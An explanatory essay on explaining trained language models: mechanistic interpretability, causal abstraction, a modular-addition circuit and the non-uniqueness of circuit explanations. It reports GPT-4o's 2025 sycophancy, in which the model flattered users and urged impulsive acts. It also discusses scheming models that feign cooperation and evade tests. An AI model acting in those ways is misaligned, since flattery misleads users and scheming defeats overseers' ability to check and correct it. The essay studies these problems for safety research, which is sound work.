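# Mechanistic, quantitative and historical explanation of trained AI systems

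## What it means to explain a trained model

Mechanistic, quantitative and historical explanation are three ways researchers account for the behaviour of a trained AI system. A mechanistic explanation describes the system's parts, what each part does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour. A quantitative explanation gives numerical predictions or includes a measure of how well it fits the system. A historical explanation traces the behaviour to events in training. People who build, test or regulate AI models often want to know why a model did something, but they disagree about what would count as an answer.

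Flattery is a convenient example because OpenAI has publicly tried to explain a case of it. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this kind of behaviour sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Suppose a user tells such a chatbot that they plan to put all their savings into selling soup by post, and it calls the plan brilliant. Why did it do that?

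### How training sets the weights

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text as numbers and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The calculation contains adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Programmers write the form of the calculation but do not choose the weights.

Training sets the model's weights, starting from random values. Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "I like my coffee with cream and". The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the next word in the training text is "sugar", the training program uses the probability of that word to compute the loss, a measure of error. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word. A probability of 0.01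 for "sugar" gives a loss of about 4.6, and 0.5 gives about 0.7.

Next the program works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

The program therefore moves each weight in the direction that would lower the loss. It averages the slopes over a batch of examples before each step, and it takes an enormous number of steps.

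This training produces a model that continues text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers add a further stage called post-training. In an outline quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), OpenAI says it starts with the pre-trained model and trains it on examples of ideal responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

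OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that developers design the rules of training, not the specific behaviours that emerge. A model can call a user's plan for a soup business brilliant without anyone having written an instruction to praise it. If flattering answers happened to score well, training slightly adjusted a great many weights in whatever direction made flattery more likely. Someone with the file of weights can read each one exactly and still not know why the model called the plan brilliant.

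A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save partway through training, so a series of checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared. A random seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and often the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce models with different weights and sometimes different behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that even high-level findings about a model can depend on the seed.

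### What interpretability researchers look for

Interpretability is the effort to find out what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies their internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals as well as its inputs and outputs, and supports causal claims by changing something inside the model. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay that helped to launch the search for circuits in neural networks, compared this work to the arrival of the microscope in biology.

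Researchers start by looking at a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between a particular input and its output. Activations change with every word of a conversation, while the network's weights stay the same. A single unit of the network, called a neuron, may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look instead for a direction, a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. A feature is a property that the network represents with a neuron, a direction or something similar. For instance, a flattering chatbot might have a direction along which activations are high whenever the user sounds proud of something.

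Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and that the feature causally affect behaviour associated with that concept. A direction that activates for proud users but doesn't affect the reply would fail the second test. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the thing inside the network (the direction) and sometimes for the property it represents (the user's pride). What a chatbot represents about its users is a separate question from where in the network it does so.

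A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that together carry out a task. Here, some components might detect the user's pride, others might pass that information on, and others might make words of praise more probable. To test a proposed circuit, researchers change one part while holding the others fixed and observe the output. These interventions can include switching a component off, replacing its activation with one from a different input, or pushing the activations along a chosen direction.

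*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes one way to search for circuits. The researchers first trained models in which most of the weights are zero, which leaves far fewer connections to untangle. They then studied a set of simple behaviours, much simpler than flattery. For each one, they cut the model down to the components that the behaviour needs. They removed a component by freezing it at its average activation over the training text, so that it no longer carried information about the current input. The remaining components formed the candidate circuit.

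### Four questions in one "why"

The question about the soup plan is really several questions, with different facts as their targets:

- Why did the model give this output on this input?
- Why does this model have a tendency to flatter?
- Why did training produce that tendency?
- Why do models of this kind tend to flatter?

If the question is about one output, the answer is whatever in the message and the network tipped the reply towards "brilliant", perhaps the hopeful tone or the mention of life savings. Researchers can reword the message and see what changes. They can also look for what Barez and colleagues call a query-level circuit, which traces how features interact to produce the model's decision on one input.

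A model's tendency to flatter spans thousands of conversations, and a trace of the computation in one may not explain the others. The model could praise business plans through one mechanism and bad poems through another. Researchers who want to explain the general capability define it by a set of queries and look for a small group of components sufficient to reproduce the behaviour across the whole set. Flattery is difficult to study this way because it can unfold over many tokens, as in a warm paragraph about soup, while most current techniques for finding circuits account for only a single token. Barez and colleagues regard multi-token behaviour as an open difficulty.

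OpenAI's own explanations were about training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's follow-up, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. This account describes events that happened before our soup seller wrote to the model. It could be correct even if nobody knew which components of GPT-4o produce the flattery, and it doesn't explain why the reply to this message was "brilliant" rather than "bold".

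Answering the question about models of this kind requires evidence from more than one model. Suppose a developer trains ten chatbots by the same recipe with ten different seeds. If all ten flatter users, the particular seed cannot be what makes the difference, and the explanation should cite something the runs share, perhaps that users reward agreement. If only two do, the explanation for those two should include chance. Biderman and colleagues note that a researcher who studies a behaviour across seeds has already chosen to treat the details of any one seed as noise. Barez and colleagues make a general claim of this kind when they write that sycophancy arises mainly during post-training and because of it. This narrows the search but does not yet identify what in post-training is responsible.

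People can switch between these questions without noticing, even in technical work. Biderman and colleagues give the example of data attribution, the attempt to find the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how much each example influenced the model in the actual training run. An example can matter a lot in one sense and little in the other, because data that comes late in training tends to influence a model more.

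### Mechanism, measurement and history

Whether an explanation is mechanistic is independent of whether it is precise and numerical, and researchers produce explanations that are both, only one, or neither. The circuits below are invented for illustration.

| | Quantitative | Qualitative |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | A measured circuit: these components produce the praise, and with all others switched off the model still flatters 90% as often | An unmeasured circuit story: one component registers the user's pride, and a later one makes words of praise more likely |
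| Not mechanistic | A scaling law: the loss falls by a predictable amount as models and computing budgets grow | A verbal account of training: thumbs-up ratings rewarded agreeable answers, so the model came to flatter |

A scaling law can forecast the loss of a model that has not been trained yet, without describing the model's internal parts. The circuit explanation names parts and the order in which they act, but gives no amounts. Although it is qualitative, it can be tested by intervention. If someone switches off the pride component and the model's praise falls, they learn that the praise depends on that component and that the component increases it. They do not learn how much of the flattery runs through the component, or how much would still occur through other routes.

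History is a third dimension, which the table leaves out. Philosophers of science distinguish constitutive explanations, which describe a system's parts, from etiological ones, which describe its causes. A historical explanation can include mechanisms, numbers, both or neither. Researchers studying the history of one mechanism found that induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, form abruptly early in training. Biderman and colleagues also cite a finding that checkpoints from partway through a run are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which text the final model will memorise. This is a numerical result about a model's training history, and it doesn't depend on identifying a circuit. OpenAI's account of the thumbs-up signal is a history that includes neither numbers nor internal parts.

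Some explanations describe neither a mechanism nor the model's training history. "The chatbot flatters more when users mention their feelings" would, if true, describe only the finished model. Scaling laws are a borderline case because they relate the loss to choices developers make when setting up a training run, such as the model's size and the computing budget, but don't describe what happens during the run.

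The dimensions are separate because two models with identical weights compute identical probabilities for the next token, however each was trained. A complete description of the computation would therefore not include the training history. Even with a complete record of the training data and rewards, we would still need to work out how the model computes its outputs.

### A taxonomy with four axes

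*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that research on language models mixes several styles of explanation without a clear account of how they differ. Its examples are mechanistic interpretability, the study of training dynamics and statistical learning theory. Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience, it sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation.

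Level of organisation is how coarse the description is. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar idea, borrowing three levels from cognitive science: the function that shapes a system, the solution the system seems to find, and the way weights and units implement that solution. For the flattering chatbot, these might be pleasing the people who rate its answers, detecting what the user hopes to hear and agreeing with it, and the directions and connections that do the detecting. Temporal scope distinguishes a historical explanation from an account of the finished model. Scope of generalisation runs from one reply about soup to all chatbots that developers train on user ratings. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) had a comparable axis from the particular to the general, and crossed it with one from the mechanistic to the social.

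Mode of analysis is the least self-explanatory of the four axes. Presumably it separates ways of arriving at an explanation, such as breaking a network into parts or deriving its behaviour from a theory of learning. No axis is named for measurement, so the demand for it either falls under mode of analysis or applies to all four.

The ICML paper applies its taxonomy to two much-studied phenomena, in-context learning and grokking. A model learns in context when it picks up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. A network groks when it begins, often suddenly, to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. The framework is meant both to sort the explanations that researchers already give and to set out what a more mature science of language models would require.

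### The parties to the dispute

Researchers disagree about which of these explanations, if any, should set the standard for the rest. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the explanations the field produces as model-level, ontic (roughly, about things really present in the network), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Supporters of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability, whose main representative is Leo Gao, seek a complete explanation of this kind and want metrics to track progress towards it. Neel Nanda and other pragmatists reply that partial understanding is enough if it helps to make models safe, and they are willing to use methods that don't examine the model's internals. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have criticised mechanistic interpretability for reductionism, the view that a whole is best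 explained by its smaller parts. Williams and colleagues reject that criticism and defend explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes require different descriptions and no level is privileged. Biderman and colleagues want the field to study why a model developed a behaviour. They accept that explanations of single outputs are useful, for example to companies that must vouch for their products, but consider them scientifically limited.

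## Mechanistic explanation and the case for requiring it

Researchers who think explanations of AI models should describe mechanisms take this standard from the philosophy of biology. Philosophers known as the new mechanists pointed out that neuroscientists and molecular biologists usually explain something by describing how it works, and seldom by citing laws of nature. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do.

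Their main example is a nerve cell whose inside becomes less negatively charged when a signal arrives. A protein in the cell's membrane has a corkscrew-shaped section with positive charges. The change in voltage repels those charges, the corkscrew turns, and a pore opens. Another section of the protein moves into the pore and makes it selective for sodium. Positively charged sodium ions then flow into the cell.

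A complete description of a mechanism shows how each stage produces the next. If biologists cannot yet say how one stage produces another, Machamer and colleagues call the account a sketch. The description also has to stop at some level, and biologists usually stop at molecules and ions, going on to quantum physics only when a problem forces them to. Machamer and colleagues do not claim that all explanations describe mechanisms.

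A mechanistic explanation can be intelligible and still be wrong, so it needs a test of whether the parts it names produce the effect. In 1954 James Watson proposed that amino acids fit into differently shaped holes in RNA, which put them in the right order to form a protein. The parts and activities he described could have produced proteins. But biologists then found that the RNA they had in mind was very similar across species, so its holes were unlikely to account for such different proteins.

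### Testing whether a part belongs

Craver proposed such a test in 2007 and called it mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing what the part does changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich illustrate the test with a roundworm that backs away when its head is touched. Researchers can silence one touch-sensitive neuron and see whether the worm still retreats, or stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm retreats without being touched. They can also touch the worm and see whether the neuron fires.

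Critics objected that half of this test is incoherent. The neuron's firing is part of the worm's retreat, so nobody can change the retreat as a whole without changing its parts. Craver and colleagues revised the test in response. An experimenter who touches the worm's head changes only the starting condition of the behaviour. If the touch makes the neuron fire and the firing makes the worm retreat, the neuron lies causally between the touch and the retreat.

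They also added a matching condition, which requires the neuron's activity to be of the same kind and in an overlapping range in all the experiments. Overstimulating the neuron can kill it, but a touch never drives it that hard, so its death would not be evidence about the retreat. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the revised test reduces the relation between a mechanism and its parts to causal mediation, in which one event affects another by way of a third. This reduction would matter little to someone studying a neural network, who mainly wants to know what the output depends on.

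Passing the test is enough to show that a part belongs to the mechanism, but some parts that belong to it fail. If a surgeon removes one of a person's kidneys, the other takes over, so the result doesn't show that the removed kidney was filtering blood. Neural networks can also have backup parts that take over when another part is removed.

### What AI researchers mean by "mechanistic"

AI researchers use the word less consistently than the new mechanists do. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image classifiers, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the most influential pixels in a picture. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four current uses of the term:

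- research that finds causal mechanisms in a model's internal representations
- any research that describes a model's internals
- work by a particular community, which grew out of AI safety
- all research on interpretability, especially of language models.

A study showing only that a direction in a chatbot's activations correlates with the user's pride would describe the model's internals but not identify a causal mechanism.

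Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, under which an explanation must follow the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe use induction heads to show how much this would exclude. Given "ABABA", these components attend to the token that followed an earlier "A", which helps the model predict "B". An end-to-end explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. Most early work in the field would not meet this standard and consists of what Machamer and colleagues call sketches.

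Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four-part definition of mechanistic interpretability is close to the causal sense of "mechanistic". One part requires explanations to be model-level, meaning that they are about the neural network alone. The chatbot that a customer uses is a larger system, with software that picks tokens and perhaps tools such as web search. They accept that restricting explanations to the network is a limitation, because the larger system is what acts in the world. For instance, model-level explanations may not be enough when several AI agents work together.

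An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions that help people predict it. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with citing a correlation (ice cream sales rise with the temperature), a purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) or a general law. "The chatbot flatters people in order to please its raters" cites a purpose, so it is not a causal-mechanistic explanation. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. For example, the claim that a circuit produces all of a model's flattery is false if the model flatters just as much without that circuit.

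OpenAI's account of its thumbs-up signal does not meet this definition because it describes events in training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they are not implying that other kinds of interpretability are useless.

### Do networks contain explanations?

The definition rests on a bolder claim, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Explanatory View. They argue that a model can only handle new cases well if it has learned regularities in its training data, and that learning these creates structure inside the model. In their view, the computations that use this structure are already an implicit explanation of the model's behaviour. They call the idealised version of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and see the researcher's job as extracting it.

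Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Suppose two pupils both say that six sevens are 42, but one has memorised the multiplication table and the other adds 7 six times. The explanation "they add 7 six times" predicts both pupils' answers, so it is behaviourally faithful to both, but it is explanatorily faithful only to the pupil who adds. For an explanation of a network to be explanatorily faithful, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require its intermediate values to match the network's activations closely at each layer.

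It is a stretch to call a computation an explanation when nobody has understood it. But the claim doesn't need that word to be useful. If a network computes its answers by some particular series of steps, an account of those steps can be right or wrong, even when it predicts every output. (Whether only one account can be right is a further problem.)

The harder question is whether people could understand the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that the algorithms by which networks generalise are human-understandable, and they think mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless this is true. They concede that models may have memorised some answers or rely on many faulty heuristics. A faithful account of such a model might be little more than a very long list of those answers and heuristics.

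### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network follows the steps of a proposed algorithm. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) credits Geiger and colleagues with first applying it to interpreting AI models. Researchers treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable depends on others and an experimenter can override any of them. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, under some mapping between them, matching interventions give matching results.

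The standard experiment is the interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The test goes as follows:

1. Write the proposal as an algorithm: S = x + y, and the output is S + z.
2. Choose the group of neurons that is supposed to hold S.
3. Run the network on one input, say 4, 5 and 6, and record the activations of those neurons. In the algorithm, S is 9.
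4. Run the network on another input, say 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the same neurons with the recorded activations.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. S becomes 9 while z stays at 3, so the output is 12.
6. Compare the outputs.

If the network also gives 12, the proposal has passed one test. If it still gives 6, the neurons make no difference to the answer. An answer of 15 would suggest that they hold the sum of all three numbers. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness. A score of 100% on every possible swap would make the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network for those inputs and variables, and a lower score makes it approximate at best.

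If the network spreads S across many neurons, researchers first apply a reversible transformation to the activations, such as a rotation, that gives S its own coordinates. They then swap those coordinates and reverse the transformation.

An interchange intervention is similar to stimulating the worm's neuron, but it has the advantage of using activations from a real run of the network, so each is a value the network produces in normal use. This partly meets Craver's matching condition, although the swapped activations may be combined with others that they don't normally occur with.

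### A network that learned to add on a circle

The best-known success of mechanistic interpretability is a small network that does addition modulo 113. This is like addition on a clock with 113 hours. 50 + 80 is 130, which is one full turn plus 17, so the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of network used in today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get nearly all the others right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues investigated how the network did this.

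They found that the network places each number on several circles at once, with different spacing between successive numbers on each. On a circle with frequency k, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × k × n ÷ 113. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

On the circle with frequency 14, ignoring full turns, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after subtracting a full turn, which is also the angle for 17. Adding the angles therefore performs both the addition and the wrapping around at 113.

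The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, which are the coordinates of points on the circle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For our two numbers, the cosine is 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528), or about 0.79. The sine is 0.940 × 0.849 + 0.341 × (−0.528), or about 0.62. These are the coordinates of the point at 38.2°.

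Finally, the network scores every possible answer from 0 to 112. The score on each circle is the cosine of the angle between the computed point and the point where that answer sits. It is 1 if the points coincide and lower if they do not. One circle would not separate the answers very well. With frequency 14, the number 25 sits only about 3° from 17, so it scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from all five circles, and 17 is the only answer that gets 1 on every one. If each circle has equal weight, the scores for 17 and two wrong answers are:

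| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues first suspected that the network used this method because they saw wave-like patterns throughout it. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The formula for the network's final scores accounted for 95% of their variation. Even good fits like these are only correlations, so the researchers then intervened on the network.

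They replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values given by the formulas. The network's already tiny loss rose by 3%, and its accuracy did not change. They also found that the output weights use ten directions in the middle layer, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each frequency. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing (about 4.73).

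The researchers then removed parts of the final scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, presumably because the rest was mostly noise.

Together these experiments come close to meeting Craver's standard. Two numbers at the input produce the predicted activity in the ten directions, and without that activity the answers are useless. The account also predicts that an interchange intervention, copying the activity in the ten directions from a run on 50 + 80 into a run on 3 + 4, would make the network answer 17.

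I think this is about as good as mechanistic explanation of a neural network gets.

It also took a great deal of manual work, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, and the task was simple enough for a single circuit to solve. They expect larger models to use bigger circuits, and more of them.

The explanation has also helped researchers understand how networks learn multiplication modulo 113. This case shows that a mechanism can look complicated when it is described in the wrong terms. Earlier analyses found every frequency in use, which suggested a messier and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to the analysts' choice of waves, which suit addition but not multiplication. Analysis with waves suited to multiplication shows that the network converts the problem into addition using discrete logarithms, which represent each number as a power of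 some fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

### The argument for requiring mechanism

Why should anyone insist on explanations of this kind? The main argument has three premises:

1. Models that behave alike in tests can differ inside.
2. Some of these differences affect what the models do in new situations.
3. Only knowledge of the inner causes reveals such differences in advance.

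If all three are true, anyone who needs to know how a model will behave in new situations needs a mechanistic explanation.

Leo Gao makes a version of this argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post written after some researchers, including a team at Google DeepMind, had turned to more pragmatic work. Gao's example is scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing other goals. A scheming model and an honest one may be very hard to tell apart by their behaviour. Gao compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by having it print messages, which gives the programmer a few clues at a time. Studying the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once.

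Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that, for safety, developers should find out how a model's components work together as well as test the model. Developers cannot test a model on every possible input, so one that passes its tests may still fail unpredictably on something new. They give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images from the internet with text, which classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label that reads "phone" on it. A similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport would be dangerous.

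### Do the premises hold?

Models can behave alike but work differently inside. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. A table of all 12,769 answers would also do the task.

Such differences do not always matter. Two networks that get all 12,769 sums right give the same answers, however they work. But the difference mattered a lot in Nanda and colleagues' network. After 1,400 passes through the data, it had memorised the training pairs but still failed on the unseen pairs, so someone who tested it only on the training pairs would have found nothing wrong. Chatbots receive new inputs all the time, so some of their inner differences plausibly matter too.

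The weak point is the claim that only mechanistic explanation can reveal such problems. Testing on unseen pairs was enough to tell the memorising network from the finished one, and CLIP's weakness is easy to demonstrate by putting a paper label on an apple. Kästner and Crook reply that ordinary reliability testing would not have foreseen CLIP's problem, and that identifying the label as influential does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP did find an explanation, which is that some of its neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

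That improves our understanding, but knowledge of training can also suggest which tests to run. Someone who knew that CLIP had learned from images and text on the internet might have guessed that printed words would affect its output, and could then have checked. Similarly, someone who knew that OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up ratings as a reward would have had a reason to test for flattery before the update went out.

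Some differences are much harder to find from the outside. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the addition network's loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the unseen ones while its circuit for adding on circles was forming. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies from the network's outputs hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more over this period, which showed that the network was coming to depend on them. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this change, which later allowed the network to generalise. However, the researchers knew which frequencies to remove only because they had already studied the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

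The premise is most plausible for scheming. A model that can recognise a test may behave well in every test developers can think of. The training record might show that the rewards favoured concealment, which would be a good reason for suspicion. But it might not show whether this particular model had learned to scheme, since runs with the same recipe can turn out differently. Evidence from inside the model could distinguish between hypotheses that fit both its behaviour and its training history.

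### Can researchers meet the requirement?

The argument also assumes that researchers can get the knowledge it requires. In support of this, Kästner and Crook cite a curve-detecting circuit in an image classifier. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. One of them then followed that description to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook take this as strong evidence that the description was right. They add that people can benefit without explaining every parameter of a model, and that some of the work could be automated.

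Gao also sees progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues' sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity, though the team built these models to be easy to interpret. Gao also admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so they use weaker metrics and try to work up to stronger ones.

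One commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is attainable, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might invalidate it. The commenter also mentions self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that researchers have switched off. As in the kidney example, a component can matter even though removing it changes little. Another commenter argues that the ambitious approach is still worth pursuing, because developers who train against simpler warning signals reward models for hiding what the signals detect.

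Gao's further reason for seeking mechanisms is that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones. Someone who understands a software fault has a better chance of knowing when the software will break again than someone who just changed settings until it worked. The addition research offers some support, since the explanation of addition helped to explain multiplication. But a change in training settings was enough to produce a different mechanism for the same task, which is a reason for caution.

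Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic explanation takes a lot of time, money and skill, and may be worth doing only when the stakes are high. In those cases, they think it may be reasonable to require some degree of mechanistic explanation before anyone deploys a system. They see the delay as a possible benefit because it would give slow political processes time to react. The qualification "some degree" matters because no existing technique could supply a complete mechanistic explanation by the strictest metrics Gao describes.

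## Whether a model has one correct mechanistic explanation

The argument for requiring mechanistic explanations relies on the assumption that good tests would identify the right one. Suppose two researchers give contradictory explanations of why a chatbot flatters its users, and both explanations pass every test. Someone trying to predict how the chatbot will behave in new situations would have no basis for choosing between them.

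Statisticians face a similar problem, and call a quantity identifiable if the data and the statistical model's assumptions together allow only one value for it. Suppose a shop sells soup and bread only as a pair, for £6. Any two prices that add up to £6 fit the receipts, such as £4 for soup and £2 for bread, or £5 and £1. More receipts for the pair would not narrow down the separate prices, so only their sum is identifiable. One sale of soup without bread would show both prices.

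*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. It calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the field's own criteria. Researchers seldom say that they expect a single explanation, but Méloux and colleagues collect examples of papers that describe finding "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one.

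### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search completely to check whether explanations are unique. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. They looked for explanations built from logic gates, which are simple operations on 0s and 1s such as AND and OR.

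Researchers generally search for explanations in one of two ways. One, which Méloux and colleagues call "where then what", is to find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute. The team listed every possible circuit in the XOR network, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 that made no mistakes. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for gates that fitted its activations, given the gates they had already assigned to the neurons feeding into it. They found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

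It may seem odd that one circuit could have hundreds of interpretations. The reason is that activations are graded while a gate's output is 0 or 1, so the interpreter has to choose a threshold. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, and one of its neurons works like this:

| Inputs | Activation | Read with a threshold of −0.003 | Read with a threshold of 0.321 |
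|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Highest | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Lowest | 0 | 0 |

With the lower threshold, the neuron is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. With the higher threshold, it is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. The neuron beside it can be read in the same two ways. In half of the 24 interpretations, the first neuron is NAND and its neighbour is NOR, and in the other half the gates are swapped.

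The other strategy, "what then where", starts with an algorithm and searches the network for it. The team tried two algorithms for XOR on their main example, using interchange interventions to test every group of neurons. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for "where then what" and from 8 to 3,700 for "what then where". Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

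Part of this multiplicity comes from describing neurons as logic gates. Both g
labels for the neuron in the table refer to the same activations, and "roughly counts how many inputs are 0" describes them better than either label does. But better descriptions would not merge the 85 circuits, because they contain different parts of the network. Each circuit can compute XOR by itself, but this doesn't show that the whole network relies on it.

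It is also unusually easy to find many explanations for XOR, since there are only four combinations of inputs to account for. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then stopped changing significantly. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so their explanations may be much more constrained. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models could be different, but want anyone who believes this to show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in just the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

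### Is one explanation necessary?

A pragmatist could reply that several explanations are fine if each helps people predict or control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Williams and colleagues, as pluralists, also reject what they call the "One True Decomposition". They think researchers should judge descriptions of networks by their usefulness, as biologists do when they describe an animal by its organs, cells or molecules.

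This reply works well for explanations that answer different questions. It is less convincing for the XOR networks, where the competing explanations answer the same question. Méloux and colleagues held fixed both the behaviour they were explaining and the way they simplified it.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Anyone who only wants to predict XOR can use any of the 85 circuits. But disabling one circuit that is sufficient for flattery may not stop a model from flattering people, because the model may contain other sufficient circuits. The problem is worse for Gao's example of scheming. If the tests of mechanism accepted both an "honest" and a "scheming" explanation of the same model, developers could not use them to determine whether the model was scheming, which was the case meant to justify the tests.

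### A mapping that can fit anything

Another problem is the choice of mapping between a network and an algorithm. Researchers usually use a rotation to give a variable its own coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated transformations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the transformation can be any reversible function, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm that has the same outputs.

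The proof relies on assumptions that Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable. One is that different inputs always produce different activations. Another is, roughly, that every possible output results from some pattern of activations.

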